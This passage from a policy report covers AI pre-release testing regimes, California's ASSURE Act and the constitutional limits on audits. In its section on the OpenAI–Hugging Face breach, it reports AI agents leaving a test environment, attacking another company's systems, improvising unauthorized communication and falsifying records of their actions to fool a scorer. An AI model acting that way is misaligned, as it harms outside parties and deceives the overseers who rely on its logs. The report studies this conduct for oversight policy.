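| China's filing system | The provider's test report, questions and keyword list | Yes, by withholding the filing | Which services have completed filing |
| UK AISI | Whatever the developer agrees to, sometimes with safeguards off | No | Summaries and technical reports |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (not passed) | Code, training data, weights and other details, on request | Only if the developer does not cooperate | Little, because the tests are classified |
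| US order of June 2026 | Models that developers volunteer | Not under the order | Little; both the benchmark and the framework are secret |
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | The controls do not depend on a test | In effect, yes | That the restriction exists |

### The case for public examiners

Unlike Illinois's auditors and the FRONTIER Act's IVOs, a government tester does not depend on developers for its fees. Khan points out that government assessment could be more independent than a new private industry, and also faster to set up because there are only about five frontier laboratories.

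Governments also have information that private assessors lack. To judge whether a model would really help someone make a biological weapon, an assessor has to know at which steps most attempts fail, and states rightly keep much of that secret. But Khan warns that the clearances and arrangements needed to share this information do not yet exist in usable form, and that creating them may be harder than gathering the intelligence was.

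A public body can also have the power to act on what it finds. OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about this in their June 2026 proposals. OpenAI's proposal would require CAISI to test models before release but would not let it block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the testing deadline. Anthropic proposed a system like American aircraft certification, in which the government could block or reverse a release if the model failed.

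OpenAI's deadline protects developers from waiting indefinitely for CAISI to finish testing. It also means, as Khan observes, that the test binds companies only to the extent that CAISI has the staff to finish on time. If Congress cut CAISI's budget, it would be deregulating AI without having to vote on deregulation. A fairer rule would let the agency extend the deadline once, for a fixed period, if it gave its reasons in writing.

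### Staff, delay and political misuse

Frazier and Rozenshtein thought it an open question whether CAISI could have handled the 90-day reviews in the May draft. They cite a recent period in which developers released six models in three months. At that rate, the average number of reviews under way at any time would be

2 models a month × 3 months = 6.

With 30-day reviews it would be two. Shortening the review therefore reduces both the agency's workload and the developer's wait, but gives each team less time to find problems. An agency could also focus on models clearly more capable than their predecessors.

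Opponents of vetting worry more about the economy. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that practitioners should develop standards through experience, and warns that government licensing could protect established companies from new ones. That is a reasonable objection to the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, but Congress could address it with a size threshold. RANE warns that limits on American releases could help Chinese rivals. But those rivals must pass China's own review before offering a chatbot to the public at home, which takes much longer than 30 days if the three-to-six-month estimate is right.

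Government testing before release could be misused politically. The James Madison Institute argues that an administration with control over a company's revenue can extract concessions from it, including over what a model is allowed to tell people. China's testing system shows that such misuse is realistic, since most of its tests concern speech.

Conner gives the example of an election in which the administration secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee. He also notes that when Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June, the Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with the company since February. He accepts that another administration might have made the same decision about Mythos for good reasons. But because the benchmark is classified and the rules are unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether a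 decision was based on security or a grudge.

Some critics of the ban still want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agrees with Anthropic on that point but calls what the administration built "arbitrary" and "post-hoc". Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that without a settled process, a White House under pressure would improvise and overreach. Commerce acted against Anthropic less than three weeks later, after Trump had signed the order but before agencies had designed the framework.

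A statute could reduce the risk without making the tests public. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the test questions classified but publishing the threshold of computing power or capability that triggers a review, so that developers know whether they are covered. Conner wants Congress to give the president temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders come close to this. It would also help if the testers were separate from the officials who decide on a ban and recorded their findings before that decision, so that a judge could compare the findings with the decision.

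### Keeping models safe during tests

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Department collect the weights of every leading American model. A spy who got into the department could steal all of them at once, whereas today they would have to break into each company separately. The department runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and has long experience guarding secrets, but the bill contains no rules on how to store the weights or when to delete them. Trump's order is better on this point because it makes government access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider threats.

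Most tests don't require the government to hold a copy of the model, because examiners can work on the developer's own machines, as the European rules allow. An agency could limit its demands for the weights to cases where it has reason to distrust the company's systems.

Models can also take unauthorized actions during the tests themselves. AISI cites recent cases from cybersecurity tests, including one from its own incident reports. When it tested GPT-6 Astra before release, it used other AI models to simulate the whole environment, so that nothing Astra attempted could reach a real computer.

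## The OpenAI–Hugging Face breach and California's ASSURE Act

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test left their test environment and entered the systems of the AI hosting company Hugging Face. Of the three state frontier AI laws, only California's SB 53 was in force at the time, and it did not clearly require OpenAI to report the breach. Most of what the public learned came from documents that the two companies chose to publish. On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act, which would require much faster reports and put state-assigned examiners inside the largest developers.

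### What outsiders learned, and when

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it earlier that week. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were involved. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions, saying the company was still investigating. By the end of the month, Hugging Face had published a long report on the attack, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its blog post, according to Fortune.

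OpenAI published its full account on 26 August, almost six weeks after Hugging Face's announcement. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the main model behind the breach was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Fortune reported that the document also showed OpenAI had not known about the attack while it was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed to signs of trouble that the company had not acted on in time.

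This was far more information than SB 53 would have produced. The law's text, as reproduced by the law firm Sidley, requires an incident report to include only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The law also exempts these reports from public-records requests. But OpenAI decided what to publish and when, and officials who wanted more had to press for it. A coalition of states wrote to the company in August to demand transparency, and Alabama's attorney general then opened an investigation, according to The Jerusalem Post.

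### Six days at OpenAI's offices

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let three outside researchers study how its agents had behaved. Two work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms they worked under.

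Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation. The security firm CrowdStrike also checked OpenAI's key findings, but it did so as an adviser to the company. The three researchers' report is the only independent account from inside OpenAI that the public can read.

They had planned to spend two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, bringing the total to six days. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models.

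A month before the report came out, METR described what a thorough investigation of such an incident would need, in recommendations summarized by The Decoder. The researchers had much of this information but lacked the parts that would explain why the agents behaved as they did.

| What METR says a thorough investigation needs | What the three researchers had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce its behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
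| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Staff interviews | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data to see the effect | None |

OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model and that its own researchers could not use it either. This is a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it meant no outsider could test whether the model would do the same again, or something worse.

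The two sides agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they concealed it, and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the hacking test had contributed to the behavior. The agreement excluded the questions a regulator would probably have started with: how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had compromised its own systems, how the behavior arose in training, and whether the company's investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

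Within this scope, the investigation revealed to the public that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, a number nobody had reported before. The extra days also helped, because on the first two visits the researchers worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They received a much broader set on the third visit, and only then learned that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was the name of an agent.

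Even six days was very little time for so much material. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. If the average was 2 million, or about 1.5 million words, the full set would come to nearly 2 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need

1.95 billion ÷ (250 × 60 × 2,000) = 65 years.

The researchers therefore left most of the reading to AI agents and checked samples by hand. They warn that the agents made mistakes, some of which the researchers probably missed. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model and one of the two models involved in the breach. There is no evidence that this biased the findings, but an independent review would not normally rely on a product of the company under review.

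OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The researchers state that any removals important to their conclusions are noted in the report. This is reassuring, but readers cannot verify it.

The most revealing limit was self-imposed. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgment calls on drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and are unusually candid about this influence, but their account shows that investigators who depend on an invitation can feel pressure even when no one applies it.

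### Did SB 53 require a report?

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them are a breach of a model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model "causing death or bodily injury", and harm from a catastrophic risk. Nobody has reported that the Hugging Face breach caused any of these harms.

The fourth kind, which does not require injury, covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It applies only if the deception occurs "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

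The breach comes closer to meeting this definition than the state implies by saying it fell below the threshold. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that at least 7 percent of the transcripts contained small falsifications. The agents did this mainly to fool an automated scorer, so lawyers could argue over whether they were deceiving "the frontier developer". The exception for evaluations might not apply, because the evaluation the agents were in measured whether they could exploit software flaws, not whether they would deceive OpenAI.

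The hardest condition to meet is the increase in catastrophic risk. OpenAI could say that a break-in at one company falls far short of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. A critic could answer that estimates of the risk should change when hundreds of agents together attack an outside company without their developer noticing. Goyal and colleagues conclude that the breach did not trigger SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says only that it is unclear whether it did.

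A definition like this is hard to apply quickly, whichever reading is right. The law gives a developer 15 days to report, but the public evidence of falsified records appeared more than six weeks after the attack. A simpler trigger, such as a model gaining unauthorized access to someone else's computers, would let a developer decide whether to report on the first day.

The 15-day deadline itself would have made little difference. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, so the deadline could not have expired before 26 July, and OpenAI had announced its role by then.

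### From an executive order to a bill

Newsom responded on 18 September. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. It named four ideas for the agency to examine:

- stationing independent verification organizations (IVOs) inside large developers to carry out periodic audits
- having an IVO verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
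- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and checking regularly that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover loss of control, including the recent cases

LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) pointed out that the order revived parts of SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. That bill had included audits and a shutdown mechanism, but stationing examiners on site would go further than anything in it. The order put no new duty on developers, however. It also gave the agency until May 2027 to publish the criteria for becoming an IVO, so a program that relied on IVOs could hardly start before then.

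The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on it, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes the report's proposals. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Developers would need verified plans for shutting their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

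This was a large change from SB 53, and also for Newsom, who had objected to SB 1047's stringent standards in his veto message. His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to act in January and said that companies "do not get to grade their own safety", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the report excellent, and the auditing nonprofit AVERI urged Newsom to call a special session of the legislature. These reactions are all favorable, as expected from the governor's own press releases.

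### What the ASSURE Act would change

Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1, would turn much of the report into law by amending SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, sums it up as SB 53 with embedded evaluators, real enforcement and a lower threshold for model size. The bill would also treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk.

| | SB 53 | AB 1, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
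| Test for a large developer | Annual revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |
| Incidents to report | Mostly injury or catastrophe | Also loss of control, as in the summer of 2026 |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 24 hours; one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
| Catastrophic-risk assessment | As the developer's own framework provides | Before internal use and before release |
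| Outside examiners | None | Embedded evaluators at large developers, assigned by the state |
| Emergency orders | None | Available to the Office of Emergency Services |

The bill covers fewer companies than the November report proposed, because it applies only to frontier developers. But the new compute threshold, which matches the European one, would bring in many more models than SB 53 does. Some would belong to companies that are not at the frontier, so the second test is needed to exclude them. That test measures research spending instead of revenue, so it also covers a laboratory that spends heavily and sells nothing. The federal FRONTIER Act would leave such a laboratory in its lowest tier.

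The duty to assess a model before using it internally responds directly to the breach. SB 53's transparency reports are due when a developer releases a model, and OpenAI never planned to release the model that led the attack. The new duty could still miss a similar case. Developers assess a model's hacking ability by testing it, and the agents escaped during such a test. If "internal use" does not include testing, the riskiest moment could come before the assessment is due. Legislators could require developers to show that a test environment is secure before putting a new model into it.

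A drawback of faster reporting is that a developer may know little after 24 hours except that something has gone wrong, so the first report will often be incomplete and sometimes inaccurate. That is tolerable if officials treat it as an alert and ask for details later. A short deadline also doesn't help when the developer hasn't noticed the incident. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for days before OpenAI knew, and by then Hugging Face had contained the threat.

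The power to issue emergency orders would let the Office of Emergency Services make a developer contain an incident or disclose information about it. In the summer of 2026, a disclosure order might have been more useful. State officials could have ordered OpenAI to hand over what it knew in July instead of waiting for its report in late August. An order to contain the agents might also have helped, because OpenAI reports that they were still compromising its own systems up to 19 July. But officials could not have sent that order without knowing whose agents they were, and OpenAI did not publicly say they were its own until 21 July.

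### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner who works inside a developer and has continuing access to its systems and staff. Leading developers accepted the idea in September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other chief executives called for slower AI development. They promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

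The companies' own version lets them choose their evaluators, whereas under AB 1 the state would assign them. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Illinois's auditors need a satisfied client to rehire them, and the three researchers at OpenAI worried that companies might not invite outsiders again, but evaluators assigned by the state would not need a company to rehire them or invite them back.

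How evaluators are paid matters nearly as much as how they are assigned. The cleanest arrangement would be for the state to charge every large developer a fee and pay the evaluators itself.

Nuclear power offers a working model of direct inspection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors full-time at operating plants and funds most of its budget through fees on the industry. Federal rules give these resident inspectors the same access as regular plant employees and forbid plant staff to warn colleagues that an inspector is on the way. The NRC publishes the inspectors' findings and normally moves inspectors to another site within seven years so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect.

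American bank regulators also keep teams of examiners at the largest banks. Fees from the industry fund these regulators too, and their examiners can see almost any record. But the examination reports are confidential, because news of a weak bank could start a run on it. An AI developer has trade secrets and security flaws to protect but no depositors, so the case for keeping an evaluator's conclusions secret is weaker.

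*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the British research institute GovAI, is closer to the nuclear model on publication. It recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent problems. Evaluators would start by examining how a developer monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether its models pursue the goals they should. The first two are directly relevant to the Hugging Face breach, and an audit limited to models that customers use would cover neither.

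How much an embedded evaluator would have helped depends partly on when OpenAI's staff learned what the models were doing. OpenAI states that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, 15 days before the attack began. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had been improvising unauthorized ways to communicate since at least May. If staff knew this at the time, an evaluator working alongside them could have heard about it two months before the attack and told the state. If they discovered it only afterwards, an evaluator would have had to find it in the same logs where OpenAI's own staff had missed it. An annual auditor would have had little chance of catching it in time in either case.

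So the main benefit may come from having someone on site with a duty to inform outsiders, more than from better detection. For that to work, the evaluator must be able to contact the state without the developer's permission. A right of redaction like the one OpenAI had would defeat the purpose if it also covered what evaluators told officials.

Nuclear inspectors can compare what they see with the detailed conditions of a plant's license, but AI evaluators have no equivalent because nobody has yet agreed what a safe AI development process looks like. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Apollo Research proposes making developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. That gives evaluators something definite to test, but developers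 would choose the claims unless the state required certain ones.

### Capture and cost

Capture is the most serious danger. Evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for years may start to see problems as the staff do, or hope to work for the developer. This is a practical worry because the field is small. By the time Ziosi and colleagues published their study of California's law in November, one contributor had moved to Anthropic and one adviser to OpenAI. Such moves are not improper, but a state would have to recruit its evaluators from the same pool.

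Bank supervision shows how direct inspection can fail. In 2014 Carmen Segarra, a former New York Fed examiner who had worked inside Goldman Sachs, released recordings that she said showed colleagues deferring to the bank. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

Known remedies include rotating evaluators between companies, making them wait before taking a job with a developer, and publishing what they find. Goyal and colleagues describe a broader choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors who see less but are more independent. A state could use both. If a second team with narrower access repeated part of the embedded evaluator's work every year, the evaluator would know that others might discover a missed problem.

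The cost is harder to estimate. The investigation at OpenAI suggests that computing could add a great deal to the several million dollars a year that Brundage and colleagues estimate for continuous monitoring. Three people used $400,000 of credits in six days, or about $67,000 a day. Over 250 working days, that rate would come to

$67,000 × 250 ≈ $17 million.

A routine evaluation would not need computing at that rate, and the credits cost OpenAI less than their list price. Still, $17 million is 17 percent of the annual research budget of a developer that spends $100 million and only just counts as large, compared with 0.17 percent for one that spends $10 billion. The state could start with the biggest developers or assign smaller ones a part-time evaluator.

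### Supporters and likely opponents

Two advocacy groups, the Secure AI Project and Encode, are sponsoring AB 1. Mowshowitz reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta and the California Department of Justice, which very rarely sponsor bills, are also sponsors, and that Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author. Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill but expects legislators to fix some technical problems. He also supports its more aggressive companion, SB 27, which would limit the pace of AI research.

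Some employees of the companies that AB 1 would regulate have also welcomed it. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports both bills based on what he has heard about them, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes Google will back them. Both were speaking for themselves about a day after the bill appeared, and their support is a poor guide to how their companies will lobby. SB 53 lost its audit clause in negotiations over the summer, long after the first announcements.

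The strongest opposition will probably come from the business groups that fought SB 1047 and SB 53. Their earlier objections are stronger against AB 1, since it would expose more confidential material and cost more to comply with. Mowshowitz also expects critics to call the bill regulatory capture by the leading laboratories. He replies that the bill would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage, because its meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier developers. His argument is persuasive for those three, but less so for a company that spends just over $100 million a year.

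Congress could also make much of the argument moot by reintroducing the FRONTIER Act next year and passing it unchanged. Federal law would then probably override AB 1's rules on incident reports and outside evaluators, possibly before any evaluator had started work.

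## Trade secrets, security and constitutional limits

An evaluator whom California assigned to OpenAI under the ASSURE Act would see information the company works hard to keep secret. Three amendments to the US Constitution limit a legislature's power to make companies disclose information or admit inspectors. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, the First restricts laws that compel people to speak, and the Fourth restricts searches. None of them gives a company a general right to keep inspectors out. A duty to publish can be harder to defend in court than a confidential inspection, although legislators usually treat disclosure as the milder option.

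### Why publication destroys a secret

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken steps to keep secret. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) gives much the same definition for California and federal law. A model's weights, training methods and mix of data can all qualify. A bad safety result is a more doubtful case, because hiding it may be worth money only by keeping customers from objecting.

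Suppose a developer discovers a mix of training data that cuts the cost of a $1 billion training run by 10 percent, a saving of $100 million per run that its rivals don't have. If a state makes the developer publish the mix, every rival can save the same amount, and the developer can't sue them for using public information. Rivals learn nothing if an auditor reads the mix at the developer's offices under a duty of confidentiality, and the developer can sue an auditor who leaks it. An inspector can therefore see far more than a public summary would reveal without exposing the secret to rivals.

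### When disclosure takes property

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data to register its pesticides. The law let the agency publish some of the data and use it to assess rivals' products.

The result depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the government was bound by law to protect data that a company marked as a trade secret, so breaking that promise could be a taking. Monsanto had no such claim for data submitted before 1972, when the government had promised nothing, or after the 1978 changes, when the company knew the new terms and accepted them in return for registration. Even for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, the Court would not block the law, because Monsanto could ask for compensation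 afterwards.

In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to tell the state what was in each cigarette brand, in order of quantity. Officials could publish the lists if that might reduce health risks. The judges did not agree on the reasoning. The lead opinion weighed the economic harm, the companies' reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. It found that the companies had long relied on keeping their recipes secret and that publication would destroy the recipes' value. It also doubted that a state could treat permission to sell a lawful product as a benefit granted in exchange for trade secrets.

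Monsanto lost part of its case because it had accepted the government's disclosure terms in exchange for permission to sell its pesticides. In a 2015 case about raisins, the Supreme Court refused to treat the right to sell them as a special government benefit, and noted that raisins, unlike pesticides, are not dangerous. A state defending an AI safety law would argue that a model able to help with a biological weapon is more like a pesticide than a raisin.

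Under these cases, a takings claim against SB 53 looks weak, because a safety framework consists mostly of plans and thresholds, and developers can redact their trade secrets. A claim against a confidential audit also looks weak. The strength of a claim against inspection by a state examiner depends on what the state may do with the information afterwards, since a public-records request could make it public. The U.S. House's FRONTIER Act exempts IVO reports and supporting materials from federal records requests. The exemption does not mention the yearly compliance audits, though general records law also protects trade secrets.

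Requiring companies to admit examiners also raises a takings issue. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California took property when it made farms admit union organizers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. But the Court said that reasonable health and safety inspections would generally not be takings when the government makes them a condition of a permit, license or registration. A state that wants embedded evaluators would therefore be safer if it made their access a condition of registration.

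### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

California's AB 2013, which Newsom signed in September 2024, is the first major test of how these cases apply to AI. Since 1 January 2026 it has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. The law covers systems released since 2022 and has no company-size threshold, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Unlike SB 53, it has no exemption for trade secrets.

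Elon Musk's xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025 and published a limited summary the next day. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that consumers care how a model performs, so only competitors would benefit from details of its data. The motion claims both an outright taking and a regulatory taking, and a court would weigh the state's reasons only for the regulatory taking.

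Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. He accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but xAI had described AI companies in general rather than its own practices. It had not alleged that it used data its rivals lacked or cleaned its data in an unusual way, and it conceded that many companies' datasets overlap. xAI can try again with specifics, which it could ask the court to seal.

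xAI's best argument may be that the law reaches back to 2022, when developers choosing data had no warning that California would make them publish a summary. But Monsanto also lost its claim over data it had submitted before the government promised confidentiality. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, made such claims harder to win when it upheld an Oregon law on drug prices, holding that drug companies could not reasonably expect secrecy in a highly regulated industry. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) urged the Supreme Court to review that decision and warned that it would put any regulated company's secrets at risk. The decision may help California less with older models, since almost no AI-specific rules existed in 2022.

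Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law modest on its face. LawAI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both published training data summaries. This suggests a company can comply without revealing much, though xAI's secrets may differ from theirs. xAI said in its reply on appeal that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect.

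### When disclosure compels speech

The most lenient test for compelled disclosure comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no fees, without saying that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to disclose this. Under *Zauderer*, a government can make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

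In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit did not extend that leniency to a California law requiring large social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court found that these reports forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. It therefore applied strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling public interest and a law closely fitted to it, and held that the requirement was probably unconstitutional. California later agreed not to enforce it.

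Confidentiality does not always solve this problem. A month before *X Corp.*, the same court held in *NetChoice v. Bonta* that California probably could not make online companies assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. The companies would have given those assessments to the attorney general on request, not to the public.

In the AB 2013 case, Judge Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare products. He therefore applied an intermediate standard of review, which required the state to show that the law directly advanced a substantial interest and was no more extensive than necessary. He did not believe xAI's claim that no consumer could use the information, but he had too little evidence to decide whether California was asking for more than it needed. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning its free-speech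 claim, but not a likelihood (quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026).

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force while the appeal is pending. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the power to demand information ends. xAI had raised the same concern in its Supreme Court brief, asking whether states could make Goldman Sachs reveal how many hours its junior bankers work.

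California argues that AB 2013 covers facts about the product itself, which it calls "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports a relaxed test for accurate product information and argues that the law does not unduly burden xAI. Limiting required disclosure to product facts is reasonable. It would cover how a developer built and tested a model but not the company's working hours, although some working practices also affect safety.

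Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad free-speech ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten them less. Ben Rashkovich, whose legal group filed a brief supporting California, expects the state to win. If it lost, the ruling would not bind courts in Illinois or New York, which are in other circuits, but those courts could adopt the same reasoning.

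SB 53 is easier to defend than the law in *X Corp.* because it concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control rather than opinions about lawful speech. But a safety framework mixes facts, such as a model's score of 40 on a weapons test, with opinions that experts may dispute, such as the claim that this score makes the model safe enough. A November Ninth Circuit ruling on climate reporting hints at a similar distinction. The court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but paused reporting on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

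An audit itself raises fewer free-speech problems, because the developer mostly gives the auditor access to records it already has. Those problems return when a law such as SB 315 requires the developer to publish a summary of the auditor's findings. Legislators could reduce the risk by having the auditor or a state agency publish the summary instead.

### When an inspection is a search

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned an ordinance that let police inspect hotel guest records on demand. An owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Supreme Court struck the ordinance down by five votes to four because owners had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. An administrative subpoena, issued without evidence of a crime, would have been enough if the owner could challenge it before facing a penalty.

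Inspectors can sometimes skip that step in "closely regulated" industries, but the Court said it had recognized only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Frontier AI lacks their long history of regulation. But in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Court rejected history as the only test, because a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could then never qualify. A state could make the same argument for frontier AI, but designing a law that depends on winning it would be unwise.

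In Illinois, the developer hires the auditor and agrees on the terms of access, which makes the visit less like a government search. A court would be more likely to treat an evaluator as a government agent if the state assigned and directed the evaluator. Legislators can address *Patel* by letting a developer challenge a demand quickly before a judge and by suspending fines until the judge rules. Without that suspension, daily fines of $1 million, like those in the FRONTIER Act, could make objecting too expensive.

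| | Published safety framework | Auditor's visit | State examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking of property | Weak claim if the developer can redact trade secrets | Weak claim if the auditor must keep secrets | Weak claim if officials must keep secrets; stronger if they can publish them |
| Compelled speech | Facts are easier to require than opinions | Little risk until the developer must publish the findings | Little risk for existing records; more for new written opinions |
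| Search | Not an issue | Lower risk if the developer hires the auditor | The developer needs a chance to object first, unless courts call the industry closely regulated |

### A trade agreement with an exception for regulators

The US–Mexico–Canada Agreement, in force since 2020, also protects source code. Article 19.16 bars each country from demanding access to the source code of software owned by a company from another member country, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of selling or using the software. An American developer could invoke this protection in Canada or Mexico but not against California.

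The article makes an exception for regulators and courts, which can require a company to hand over code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action if they guard against unauthorized disclosure. According to a footnote, handing over the code does not affect its status as a trade secret, so the agreement distinguishes inspection from publication, as the takings cases do.

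The exception fits a government examiner better than a private auditor. If Congress required a Canadian developer to show its code to an IVO before selling a model in the United States, Canada could argue that an IVO is not a "regulatory body". Continuous monitoring might not count as a "specific" inspection either. Congress could avoid the first problem by having the agency request the code and appoint the IVO to examine it. The clause probably matters less for weights, since people do not write them as source code.

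### What could leak, and how to prevent it

Even a constitutional inspection can create security and privacy risks. A spy might bribe an auditor or hack the auditor's laptop to steal a model's weights or a description of the company's defenses. That description could help someone break in later. Logs that inspectors review may also contain users' private conversations.

Some of this risk exists even without auditors. Goyal and colleagues point out that people have used ordinary programming interfaces to infer details of a model's design, extract training data and train copycat models. The information an auditor could leak should therefore be compared with what a determined customer could already learn.

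The best protection for weights is never to let them leave the developer's machines. A model with 1 trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. If the developer lets only 1 gigabyte a day out of the auditor's workspace, copying the model through it would take

2,000 ÷ 1 = 2,000 days,

or about five and a half years. This limit would leave plenty of room for test results. It would do nothing to protect a training recipe that fits on one page.

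Protecting sensitive ideas during an audit requires controls on the auditors themselves. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. A government could also run background checks on auditors and restrict their later work for competitors.

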